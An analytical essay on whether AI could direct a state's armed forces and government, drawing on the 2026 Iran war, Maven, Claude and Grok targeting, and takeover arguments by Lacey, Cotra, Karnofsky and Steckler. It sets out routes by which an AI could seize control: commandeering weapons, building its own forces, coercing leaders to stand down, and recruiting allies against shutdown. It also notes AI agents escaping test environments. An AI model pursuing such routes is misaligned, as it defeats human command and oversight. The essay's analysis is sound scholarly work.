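# Could an advanced AI direct a state's military and political operations? The claims and what they would require

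## The claims and the conditions they depend on

Command and control is the military term for the people, procedures and equipment a commander uses to learn what is happening, make decisions and have orders carried out. It includes radar operators, staff officers' maps, radio networks and the rule that a captain obeys a colonel. Ministries and agencies play a similar role in civil government. For most of history, people made every decision in these systems. Computers later took over much of the work of gathering and sorting information, and armed forces have added artificial intelligence (AI) over the past decade. In 2017 the US military started Project Maven to sort surveillance video and other data with software, according to GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war*. The Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir built under that project, helped American officers pick targets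 in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026.

Some writers claim that an advanced AI could direct a state's armed forces and government, that one soon will, or that one already does. Much of the disagreement over these claims comes from different uses of the word "direct".

A decision-support system is software that gathers data, ranks options or recommends actions, and leaves the decision to a person. The US military classes its own tools as decision-support systems. In Jewish World Review's *war games*, a spokesman for US Central Command, the headquarters that runs American operations in the Middle East, says the tools do not replace leaders "or make targeting decisions". An AI *directs* an operation when its outputs determine what forces or offices do and, in practice, no person reviews or changes those outputs.

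Whether software directs strikes in practice depends on how carefully officers check its proposals. If it proposes forty targets in an hour and an officer opens each file, rejects six and approves the rest, the software has supported her decision. If she approves all forty without opening a file, the software has directed the strikes, even though she still has the formal authority to approve them. People do drift from the first habit into the second. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* raises this worry about Maven, whose targets human officers "supposedly" review one by one.

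Military writers usually describe oversight in terms of a loop. A person *in* the loop must approve each action, a person *on* the loop can only supervise and stop the system, and with humans *out of* the loop, no person takes part. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, used the first sense when he told a Pentagon briefing in April 2026 that "humans are always in the loop", as The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* reported. But these terms describe the role a procedure gives a person, while direction depends on what the person does in that role, so an officer who approves forty files without reading them is in the loop without directing the operation.

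Once someone activates an autonomous weapon system, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. Everyone is out of the loop during the attack, but the officers who chose where and when to activate the system may still be directing the battle around it. The scale of what an AI directs therefore matters. It might direct the last seconds of one interceptor's flight, a night of air strikes, a whole campaign or a ministry, and evidence that it can direct an interceptor is poor evidence that it can direct a campaign or a ministry.

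### Four claims

The boldest claim is that a state will hand the fighting of a war to AI on purpose. James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, made the case in August 2026 in Small Wars Journal's *Humanity’s Last Order* (2026). He put forward three propositions about wars after 2030, which in paraphrase run:

1. AI will control military operations entirely, at least in the early engagements that decide the war.
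2. Any military that keeps humans in the loop, or even on the loop, will lose.
3. If both of these are true, officers need to understand war more deeply than ever, and at every level.

The second proposition is based on the speed of machine combat and gives the reason for the first. The role Lacey leaves to officers explains the third. Before the war, they would write the commander's intent, a statement of an operation's purpose and limits that subordinates use to make decisions when no order reaches them. Lacey expects this document to be tens of thousands of pages long, with staffs and AI systems developing it together over thousands of simulations. Once the war starts, AI agents (systems that use tools to pursue a task over many steps) would interpret the document, and the commander would give no further orders.

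He gives the example of a swarm of 10,000 drones with ten targets to hit. If the swarm loses 1,000 drones on the first target, a tactical agent reassigns some of the other 9,000. If the enemy destroys the whole swarm, an agent with more authority diverts drones from elsewhere. If losses in the Taiwan Strait grow too heavy, an even higher-level agent may pull in forces from other regions or abandon operations there.

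That last step differs in kind from the earlier ones because abandoning the Strait is a decision about what the war is for, and a president would expect to make it. Lacey could reply that the commander's intent will have covered the case, but that requires someone to have foreseen it, and he allows that such systems may prove brittle when they meet something outside their training data. In Lacey's account, people still decide whether to start the war, though the systems may defend themselves without authorization if an enemy strikes first. People also fight on the ground afterwards if the loser refuses to accept defeat or both sides run out of drones and missiles.

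Lacey makes all this conditional on artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means models that perform every cognitive task at least as well as humans. He expects it by 2035, even after doubling the most pessimistic timeline. But he also says it would make little difference to planners if AGI never came, because the US military has enough recorded exercises, tests and simulations to train an AI specialised in war. He calls such a system inevitable and possibly months away. These claims are hard to reconcile, because his propositions do not need AGI if a specialised system is enough. If it is not enough, he has to show that training on exercises would produce sound judgement in a war that resembles none of them.

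Lacey supports the fallback mostly with the premise that war is always a matter of mathematical attrition. The Iran war raises doubts about that premise. He cites its 13,000 strikes in 38 days as proof of what AI-assisted planning can do. But O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives nearly the same count and reports that the United States still had no conclusive result almost nine months after the first strikes.

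The idea is older than Lacey's essay. The retired American general John Allen and the entrepreneur Amir Husain had already called such warfare "hyperwar". Chen Hanghui of the Chinese army's Command College had written of a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat outpaces the human brain and people must give most decisions to machines. Scharre describes both ideas in *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, and judges a war beyond human control unlikely in the near or even the middle term. Lacey's date is much earlier than Scharre's "decades", almost entirely because they differ in what they expect of AI progress.

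The *dependence* claim assumes a similar reliance on AI, but not that the AI stays obedient. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, expects every country's military to end up wholly dependent on AI for protection against other countries' AI-run militaries. A misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, could then take control. This could happen without anyone deciding to put an AI in charge, because the dependence would build up through many separate decisions that AI was indispensable.

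An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of state power by a few people who use AI in place of the human supporters a coup has always needed. The AI does exactly what its users tell it to do, so the danger comes from who those users are. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) traces the risk to AI systems loyal only to an institution's leaders, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a small group's exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, similarly fears that there could be too few "fingers on the button", with a handful of people able to operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation (The Decoder, *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*).

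The final claim, that AI already runs wars, became popular in the first weeks of the Iran war. *Nina Schick* (O'Reilly, 2026), an interview with a political commentator for the New Statesman, carried the headline "This is the first AI war". A columnist went furthest in The Jakarta Post's *AI war has arrived, but the revolution isn't done* (2026), asserting that connected AI systems ran every step from finding a target to assessing the damage, and that human commanders stood only at the "authorization margins".

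Much of this is more a label than a claim. GZERO Media also calls Iran the first artificial intelligence war, but explains that a human still makes the final decision and that most military AI is used for office work such as predicting repairs and moving supplies. Shkurti Özdemir (2026), in *The Iran case and evolution of AI in battlefield operations*, disputes even the word "first", since armies had already used AI to identify targets in Ukraine and Gaza, and prefers to call it a new threshold. Cooper gave the official answer in a March 2026 video reported by DefenseScoop, saying that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

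Neither the columnist nor Admiral Cooper settles the matter. Commanders who authorize strikes at the margins are still authorizing them, and if they read what they sign, the software has supported their decisions, though at great speed. Cooper has an interest in the answer, and a rule that people make the decisions does not show how carefully they review the strikes.

Whether the present-tense claim is true also depends on whether it refers to the strikes or the whole war. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that the targeting systems are meant to generate as many valuable targets as possible and do not address whether more strikes lead to victory. Even if Maven had chosen every target in Iran with nobody checking, the claim would be true only of the strikes, because people would still have chosen the war, its aims and its length.

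Writers often shift from one of these claims to another, but evidence for one may not support the others. The number of strikes in Iran has no bearing on whether an AI would disobey. A war that went exactly as Lacey foresees would not involve a takeover, because a government would have ordered everything the machines did. A coup using perfectly obedient AI would not require an AGI that outperforms generals if the AI were replacing guards and clerks.

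### What direction requires

In September 2026 the panel on ChinaTalk's *WarTalk*, a defence podcast, discussed why computing power "still can’t blow anything up on its own". The remark is flippant, but a serious argument starts there, and it applies to all four claims. In numbered steps:

1. An AI directs an operation only if forces or offices do what its outputs prescribe, without anyone in practice reviewing or changing those outputs.
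2. An output is a text, a plan or a signal. However intelligent it is, it moves no ship and pays no policeman.
3. Something must therefore connect the outputs to events. For the military and political operations of a state, the connection has six parts:
   - *information*: a current picture of one's own side, the enemy and the country;
   - *judgement*: the ability to choose well among courses of action, given what the operation is for;
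   - *accepted authority*: the people and institutions who receive the outputs treat them as orders;
   - *channels*: links that carry orders out to units and offices, and reports back;
   - *compliant forces*: soldiers, officials or machines that do what the orders require;
   - *continued operation*: the AI keeps running, with power and repair, and nobody switches it off.
4. If one of the six is missing, direction fails or shrinks to whatever the remaining five can support.
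5. So each of the four claims is true only where one AI, or one set of AI systems acting together, has all six at the same time.

Conditions can partly substitute for one another, which may cast doubt on step 4, but these substitutions only relax the requirements slightly and don't remove any condition altogether. A force that understands its commander's intent needs fewer messages, as Lacey's swarms do when their links fail. Robots make obedience easier to secure because they will not refuse an order, but they also make channels harder to maintain. Palladium's *War by Other Means* (2026) points out that most robotic systems need a constant wireless link, which an enemy can jam.

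Judgement is the condition an AI could come closest to meeting by its own ability, because it is a property of the system itself. If developers build a model that plans better than a general staff, no one has to grant it that skill. An AI could get only some of the information it needs on its own. It can learn a great deal from material anyone can read or buy, but to know where its own side's submarines are, or how much ammunition a brigade has left, it needs people to connect it to military reports and units to keep filing them.

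Informed people disagree most about continued operation. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky argued that AI systems could keep themselves running. He assumed that they matched humans at remote work and no more. Using estimates of the computing power needed to train and run such systems, he estimated that the computing power used to train the first one could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each, over a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces and their reserves. He granted that someone could unplug the servers, but he expected so many AI systems to recruit human allies or otherwise obtain machines that were safe from shutdown.

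Karnofsky answered the objection that software has no body by arguing that we would worry about a vast population of skilled people on another planet who attacked us using only the Internet. This comparison is more useful for thinking about numbers and skill than about repairs. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky notes in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* that AI systems do not run themselves and will need a staff of engineers and data scientists for the foreseeable future, though he also mentions a prominent researcher who expects full autonomy soon. The AIs' allies in Karnofsky's scenario would have to include such a staff.

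The channels available to an AI depend mostly on what people have built. An AI with strong software skills might get into networks that nobody meant it to reach, and in 2026 AI agents did break into companies' systems. But much military equipment has no network link, so an AI could not reach it this way.

Authority and compliant forces depend almost entirely on people. No system can make itself a lawful superior. It can persuade or threaten someone who is, but it then relies on others continuing to recognize that person's orders. Zweibelson imagines the handover in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a piece of fiction inside a military essay. An American AGI begs US leaders for access to every defence system, arguing that only it can stop its Chinese counterpart, and takes total control on 27 May 2030. Even this fictional AGI, which is clever enough to wreck civilization within hours, first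 has to ask people for access.

Karnofsky also expects people to supply most of the six conditions themselves, long before any AI turns on them. He expects them to do most of the work of making AI systems numerous and powerful, because it is profitable, and to give these systems a place in company decisions and perhaps control of robots, drones and aircraft. He adds that a world that held back from this might be more dangerous in some ways, because a single AI could then copy itself with little competition for servers.

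On this view, the four claims differ mainly in who supplies the conditions and why. In Lacey's handover, a state knowingly supplies everything except judgement to win a war. In the dependence claim, a state supplies the same things to protect itself, and the AI then uses them for something else. In the coup claim, the plotters supply what they control and use the AI so that they don't need the people who control the rest. The present-tense claim is, in effect, that the Pentagon had supplied the conditions by February 2026.

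### Do the obstacles compound?

Jake Steckler, who commanded a US Army company with attack helicopters and reconnaissance drones, took on the dependence claim in October 2026. AI agents that escape their test environments and hack companies worry him. He doubts that they are forerunners of an AI that overthrows governments by force. For that to happen, Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, argues, an AI would have to want it, it would have to be physically able to defeat or deter armies, and humans would have to be careless enough to give it the power. He sees three routes to that power, which an AI might combine:

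- *It takes the existing arsenal.* In the usual version, the military builds AI-enabled drones and other weapons, hands their control to AI, and loses them.
- *It builds an arsenal of its own*, in autonomous factories that it sets up or takes over, or by persuading enough people to do the manufacturing.
- *It gets armies not to fight.* It threatens, extorts or cajoles leaders into an order to stand down that their subordinates obey, or it controls something so dangerous, such as the nuclear arsenal, that nobody dares to resist.

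Each route depends on different conditions. To take over the existing arsenal, an AI would need access to weapons that work without their crews. An AI that built its own forces would not need obedient soldiers, but it would have to keep factories supplied and running for a long time while the old armies still existed. Getting armies to stand down would require hardly any weapons, but it would depend entirely on authority and on subordinates obeying a strange order from a frightened leader.

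Steckler then concedes that no single obstacle is insurmountable, and that a reader who takes them one at a time can always imagine a superintelligence getting past each one. His case rests on "the compounding unlikelihood of the necessary events clicking into place". Removing the physical bottlenecks would also take years, and the world would grow more alert to AI risks in the meantime.

This argument is about probability, and the invented numbers below are meant only to show its assumptions. They are not estimates, and other values would work as well. Gunitsky warns in *We're all going to die?* that percentages for events without precedent create "an illusion of precision", and Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* asks readers to examine the assumptions and the mathematics behind such figures.

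Give each of the six conditions a probability of 0.41. If they are independent, so that whether one holds has no bearing on whether another does, the probability that all six hold is the product:

0.41 × 0.41 × 0.41 × 0.41 × 0.41 × 0.41 ≈ 0.005

The chance of overcoming each obstacle is only slightly below one half, but the chance of overcoming all of them is about 0.5 per cent. If this is the right way to multiply the probabilities, Steckler has shown that the event is very unlikely.

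Now let the conditions share a cause. Call it deep military integration: the armed forces build AI into their sensors, staffs, networks and weapons until they can hardly fight without it. Give that a probability of 0.3. If it happens, each condition has a probability of 0.9, and if it does not, each has 0.2. Once we know whether integration has happened, treat the six as independent again. The probability of any single condition is then

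0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41

exactly as before. Someone who examined the obstacles one by one would find nothing changed. But the probability that all six hold is

0.3 × 0.9⁶ + 0.7 × 0.2⁶ ≈ 0.159 + 0.00004 ≈ 0.16

or about 16 per cent, more than thirty times the earlier figure. The ceiling is 41 per cent, which we would get if the six conditions always stood or fell together.

Nearly all of the 16 per cent comes from the branch in which integration happens, so halving the chance of integration to 0.15 also roughly halves the result, to about 8 per cent. Adding a seventh condition of the same sort lowers the linked figure much less, from 16 to about 14 per cent, though it cuts the independent figure from 0.5 to 0.2 per cent. If the conditions share a cause, then, their number is only a weak reason to think the outcome unlikely, and the main question is how likely that cause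 is.

There is good reason to suspect that these conditions share a cause. A ministry of defence that wants AI to help run its campaigns will connect it to the sensors, let units act on its plans, build the data links, buy drones that need no pilots, and protect the data centres. These measures are funded from different budgets but serve the same policy. If the system plans well, the ministry will also trust it more and give it more access.

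A state may integrate AI deeply and still keep one condition unlikely. Suppose integration raises five of the conditions to 0.9, as before, but leaves accepted authority at 0.2 because officers really do review what the system proposes. The chance that all six hold then falls from 16 per cent to about 3.5 per cent. In this example, Cooper's assurance that people make the final decisions would lower the chance by that much if it described practice.

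Conditions can also work against each other, and Steckler's point about time applies here. If an AI visibly meets one condition, such as by breaking into a military network, people may guard the others more closely. Suppose two conditions each have an overall probability of 0.41, but the probability of the second drops to 0.1 once the first is met. Both then hold about 4 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent if they were independent. If people learn from early incidents in this way, the real probability of all the conditions being met could be lower than the product Steckler calculates.

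None of this refutes Steckler, because he never claims that his obstacles are independent. His first obstacle is that the military is unlikely to hand over control, which he supports with evidence about equipment and slow procurement. In the example, this means disputing the 0.3. His case rests mainly on that dispute, and the compounding adds much less than it seems to. Cotra's opposing case requires that integration be likely and that it give the AI authority and obedient forces as well as sensors and software.

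Lacey's handover is no easier for either side to refute. The obstacles Steckler multiplies apply to an AI that acts against its owners. A state that has decided to let AI fight its wars will try to supply all six conditions at once, since leaving one out would waste the money it spent on the other five.

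## How today's decision-support systems turn data into strikes

The claim that AI already runs wars rests mostly on the Maven Smart System, the platform on officers' screens. Most press accounts call it Maven, but that is the name of the Pentagon's whole programme, which also includes separate software that recognises targets in images. The best way to judge the claim is to follow a single target through the platform. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, written by Matt Mande and Gregory Allen for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It draws on Pentagon demonstrations, interviews, press reports and unpublished documents from Palantir. Much of this material comes from people with an interest in selling Maven or defending the programme, and it covers Maven's capabilities in more detail than officers'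 use of it in Iran.

### One target, from sensor to strike

The table follows a hypothetical example, a missile launcher parked beside a warehouse in western Iran. It breaks down the work from when a satellite photographs the launcher to when someone decides whether to hit it again. Computer vision is software that recognises objects in images, and nominating a target means proposing it for attack.

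| Step | Conventional software and computer vision | What a language model adds | What a person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming feeds | Collect drone video, satellite images, radar and signals data | Reads documents that users upload | Decides which sources to connect |
| Detection | Draw a box round the launcher and label it | Nothing | Confirms or corrects the label |
| Fused map | Show the launcher, friendly units and other data on one map | Answers questions in plain language | Studies the map and asks for more |
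| Nomination | Turn the detection into a possible target with coordinates | Looks for patterns across many detections and suggests targets | Puts the launcher forward or leaves it |
| Ranking | Sort targets by type and importance | Helps to produce the ranked list | Sets the criteria |
| Matching with a weapon | Compare aircraft and missiles by time, distance and fuel | Suggests courses of action | Chooses an option |
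| Approval | Display the target and the chosen option | No formal part | Authorizes or refuses the strike |
| Tasking | Carry the order to a unit | No connection to weapons | Gives the order, which a crew carries out |
| Damage assessment | Show new images of the site | Reviews damage reports and drafts new target lists | Judges the result and decides what to do next |

The first two steps handle more data than human analysts could review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. The reporter Katrina Manson found that Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown. Computer-vision models search the images and put a yellow box around anything that looks like a launcher,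 and an analyst checks the label.

The fused map also reduces the work of gathering data. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said that his people used to spend 97 per cent of their time getting the data together and 3 per cent analysing it. Sometimes they carried printouts from one terminal to another. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at CSIS, described Maven to Al-Monitor (2026) as "essentially an overlay". It shows data from existing satellites, radars and unit reports on one screen.

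An officer can select the yellow box on that screen and ask what could hit the launcher. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. According to the Arms Control Association, Maven also finds the friendly unit in the best position to strike and generates a course of action for it, including the direction of attack and munitions.

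Accounts differ on which part of the software makes these suggestions. CSIS attributes them to a recommendation algorithm that ranks the available aircraft and missiles. GZERO Media attributes the recommendations of both target and weapon to Claude, Anthropic's large language model. Both may be right, because Maven has several tools with related functions, but working out which aircraft have enough fuel to reach a target doesn't require a language model. The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era* (2026) quotes the Guardian, which lists other inputs to Palantir's recommendations, including weapon stockpiles and past performance against similar targets. The Guardian also mentions automated reasoning about the legal grounds for a strike.

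Language models are more useful when the evidence is scattered. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government, told Manson that such models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. They can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions. Suppose the launcher has returned to the same warehouse on nine of the last ten nights. A language model could connect the vision model's nine labels and suggest that the warehouse is a missile depot, which would make the building a target as well. That inference is more useful than a yellow box but harder to check, because the analyst has to review ten nights of images and think of other reasons for a vehicle to park there.

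Maven and Claude together suggested targets in Iran, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to a Washington Post report that Hvylya summarised. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, described a more modest role for Claude to Scientific American. She compared it to a chatbot rather than a free-roaming agent, and said that it sits on top of existing software in a few tightly controlled places and is not connected to "effectors", the military word for things that act on the world, such as weapons.

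Palantir's own material describes something a little closer to an agent. The company documents a tool called Maven Agent Studio, which gives users interactive assistants, and its March 2026 blog post showed detections from drone sensors going to an AI agent that recommended next steps. This is compatible with Kahn's account as long as the agent only recommends, which is all it does in the published examples.

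The Arms Control Association reports that after an attack, Maven can review damage assessments and produce new target lists within minutes. If the crew drove the launcher in our example away before the missile arrived, it can go back on the list the same morning. This is the closest Maven comes to running a battle, because the results of one attack shape its proposals for the next. If officers approved each new list without reading it, the last real human decision would be the choice of criteria for the first list.

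### How many targets, and over how many days

Early in the war, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced that US forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*. Central Command (CENTCOM) put the total at about 6,000 in *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026), more than 11,000 on 28 March in *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026), and more than 13,000 on 6 April, the war's 38th day, in *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). The 13,000 figure is sometimes given as the total for the first month, but it covers 38 days, and the first month's total was nearer 11,000.

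These are counts of targets, though reporters often call them strikes. IANS's *13,000 strikes, 13 US troops killed in war with Iran* (2026), for example, has "strikes" in the headline and "targets" in the text. The two counts can differ because one bunker may take three bombs and one aircraft may hit several targets in a single flight. The counts also cover only American forces, so Israel's attacks would be additional.

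The official totals, listed in order, give a rough daily pace. The second row uses Admiral Cooper's figure, as reported by Rudaw, and the last column is calculated from rounded totals.

| Time since the war began | Targets struck in total | Average per day since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | over 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Just under 100 hours | nearly 2,000 | about 300 |
| 13 days | about 6,000 | about 450 |
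| 29 days | over 11,000 | about 310 |
| 38 days | over 13,000 | about 220 |

None of the later averages comes near the first day's pace. Caine attributed the opening attack to months, and in some cases years, of planning against this set of targets, according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. Planners had chosen many of the first targets long before the attack began, so the first day's figure of a thousand is weak evidence of how many targets Maven can find and prepare in a day.

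Targets that turn up during the fighting are a better test of speed. LatestLY reported that Caine said in April that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were "dynamic", meaning that they emerged in real time. That is a little more than 100 a day over 38 days. Maven may well have helped with the rest, since Palantir lists deliberate planning among its functions. But saving twenty minutes matters less to a planner who has had months to study a factory than to an officer watching a launcher that may drive off.

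### Where the speed-up figures come from

The best-known figures for what AI has added come from one anonymous NGA official, who in Manson's book *Project Maven* credits computer vision with a tenfold increase in daily targets and large language models with a further fivefold increase, or fiftyfold overall. GZERO Media (2026) gives Manson's figures as about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them, which implies about 100 a day before computer vision.

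It is unclear what the official was counting. CSIS describes a gain in targeting speed, GZERO Media refers to targets the system could process, and Manson's own account refers to targets the United States could hit. A processed target has a file ready for a decision, but hitting it also requires an aircraft or missile within range. Neither CSIS nor GZERO Media reports a measurement behind the numbers, and the NGA had a stake in them because it produced computer-vision models for Maven.

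The Iran war offers only a loose check on these figures. Strikes on the first day reached roughly the 1,000 that the official attributed to computer vision without a language model, and they averaged about 340 a day over 38 days. Maven may have been able to prepare 5,000 target files a day, but commanders would still have needed enough munitions, crews and targets worth attacking. If those were the limits, a fivefold gain in preparing files may have produced hardly any extra strikes. It may have let staff finish sooner or spend longer on each file, though it may have done neither.

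A better-grounded figure comes from exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. An assessment that CSIS quotes found that about 20 people using Maven could match the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 staff. But no real enemy was jamming the data links during the exercises, and the figure measures labour rather than the number of targets an air force can hit.

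It is therefore more relevant to the coup claim, in which AI replaces human supporters, than to the claim that AI runs wars. A targeting cell that shrinks from 2,000 people to 20 is an example of such replacement, although the 20 still need pilots, mechanics and a lawful order.

### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's army used AI to generate targets in Gaza more than two years before the Iran war. The journalist Yuval Abraham described two of its systems in +972 Magazine, the Gospel in 2023 and Lavender in 2024. The Gospel recommended buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender scored residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Intelligence officers told Abraham that it had at one point marked as many as 37,000 of them. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking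 intelligence.

CSIS describes Maven as an entire workflow, from the sensors to the order and the damage report. Abraham's accounts of the Gospel and Lavender concern the first half of that chain, the production of targets. Lavender's conclusions were also harder to check. An analyst who doubts that Maven has found a launcher can look at the picture, but membership of an armed group does not show in a picture. To check a Lavender score of 83, the analyst has to reconstruct the phone records and contacts that produced it. The number of suspects also depends on a cut-off that officers choose. Without any change in Gaza, lowering it from 80 to 70 would add everyone who scored in between.

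### Did Grok choose 2,000 targets?

In June 2026 several outlets reported that the chatbot Grok had played a leading part in the opening strikes on Iran. The reports stemmed from an air pollution lawsuit brought by the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, over gas turbines that power data centres for Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI develops. Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Says xAI Gas Turbines Needed for National Security* (2026) reported that the Justice Department asked a federal court in Mississippi on 15 June to dismiss the case. The department argued that the suit threatened the power supply for AI that the military was using, and it submitted sworn testimony from Stanley in support.

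The news agency AFP saw the brief. According to its report, published in the Oman Observer as *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, Stanley said that Grok was already in use within Project Maven. He separately credited the Maven Smart System with enabling US forces to send "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". The Decoder adds that he called Grok one of just four AI models that support critical operations on secret and top-secret networks.

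Later accounts merged the two statements. According to a press account that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpts, the Justice Department credited the military version of Grok itself with the 2,000 targets. If its lawyers said this, they went further than the testimony that AFP quoted. L'Orient Today's *Elon Musk's Grok was used in strikes on Iran* (2026) carried the AFP story under a line about "Grok's Maven Smart Systems", although Palantir built Maven. eWeek then ran the headline *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran*. Sheera (2026), in *US Military Used Musk’s Grok AI to Fire 2,000 Missiles at Iran*, went furthest, claiming that the military used the chatbot to fire the weapons.

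Stanley's number matches the total Cooper gave for the entire American campaign up to the first week of March. Cooper said then that US forces had struck nearly 2,000 targets with more than 2,000 munitions in under 100 hours, according to Israel National News. If Grok chose 2,000 targets, it chose practically all of them, including the ones that planners had spent months or years preparing.

The dates make this even harder to believe. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) appeared on 23 February, five days before the war, and reported that Claude had until then been the only model available in those systems. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, later said that fitting a model into classified systems takes a lot of work and that he could not simply turn on a few others. The CSIS analysts wrote after the war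 began that Anthropic had supplied Maven's language models to date, and that it was unclear whether any other company's model would be added. Grok may still have done some work inside Maven during the first four days. But Stanley's statement that it was in use by June does not establish that it was there in February, and the Justice Department needed Grok to look indispensable to support its argument about the turbines.

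Daitzman also concludes, in *When a Guess Becomes a Target*, that the public record does not establish that Grok selected targets, authorized strikes or fired weapons. He still worries, because a language model can shape a decision long before anyone approves it. For example, an analyst might note that the vehicle beside a warehouse could be a crane, and the model's summary might leave out that doubt. The officer who then approves a strike on what she believes is a launcher makes the final decision without knowing about the analyst's doubt.

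Daitzman's point applies to Claude as much as to Grok, and it weakens any assurance that covers only the final decision. But the summary is still not an order, because the officer can still open the image.

### Recommending and routing

The Pentagon plans to rely more heavily on Maven. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the defence budget, and called for "AI-enabled decisionmaking" to be the cornerstone of the department's command-and-control strategy. The budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir claims that the number doubles every six months, and CSIS infers from this that it had reached about 80,000 a year later. In April 2025, however, the Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon still had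 no framework to guide the wider effort and had yet to track progress towards concrete goals.

These systems add to the information, judgement and channels that an AI would need to direct a campaign, but they give it no authority. When an officer orders a strike on the launcher, Maven carries her order to a unit, and the crew flies because she holds command under a chain that runs up to the president. Without an officer behind it, a message with the same coordinates, weapon and route would give the crew no duty to act. According to Kahn, Claude could not send a weapon command at all.

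The models also cannot prevent the military from removing them. In March 2026, while the war was still going on, the Pentagon told its forces to stop using Claude because of a contract dispute. A Marine colonel confirmed to Rozouvan and Barton (2026, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*) that the Corps would use Maven without Claude. A more capable model would be just as easy to forbid, though perhaps harder to do without. For any of these systems to direct a campaign, someone with command authority would have to tell units to treat its outputs as orders, or enough officers would have to start approving its outputs without reading them.

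## Sensors and data

An AI that directed a campaign would need at least the picture that Maven gives an officer, and it could not count on her to remember that part of the map is out of date. Suppose it is deciding whether to order a strike tonight on the launcher beside the warehouse. It would have to know:

- *enemy positions*: where the launcher is now, and what guards it;
- *its own forces*: which aircraft can fly, and whether a friendly patrol is nearby;
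- *civilians*: whether anyone lives or works in the warehouse;
- *weather*: whether cloud will hide the site when the aircraft arrives;
- *supplies*: how many missiles the unit has left, and when more will come;
- *effects of earlier orders*: whether last night's strike already destroyed the launcher.

An error in any of these could make the order pointless or disastrous. No single sensor covers more than two or three of them.

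### What each source can show

| Source | What it supplies | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Images of places that aircraft cannot safely reach | Gaps between passes; cloud, for ordinary cameras; roofs |
| Drones | Continuous video of a road or building | A small field of view; enemy fire and jamming |
| Radar | Position and speed, by day and night | Hills and the horizon hide low-flying objects; an echo does not show who owns the aircraft |
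| Intercepts | Conversations, and the location of transmitters | Enemies encrypt, stay silent or lie |
| Human reports | Plans, moods and what is inside a building | Slow delivery; informants make mistakes or invent things |
| Logistics records | Fuel, ammunition, spare parts and crews | Units file late, and stocks change between entries |
| Open sources | Ship and flight positions, maps, photographs | Crews switch off their transponders, and anyone can post a fake |

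Resolution and delay matter more than they appear to in the table. An analyst can probably tell a 12-metre launcher from a lorry if each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, which makes the launcher 40 pixels long, but probably not at 3 metres per pixel, when it is only 4 pixels long. Even a perfect image goes out of date. After half an hour, a launcher that drives at 40 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. Roads narrow the search, but the coordinates in the file no longer give the launcher's position.

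Enemies also camouflage their equipment, and Matviyuk, a Ukrainian, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets as a result. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 show that Maven's recognition software identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Newer models may have narrowed the gap with people, but no model can recognise a launcher that the camera did not capture.

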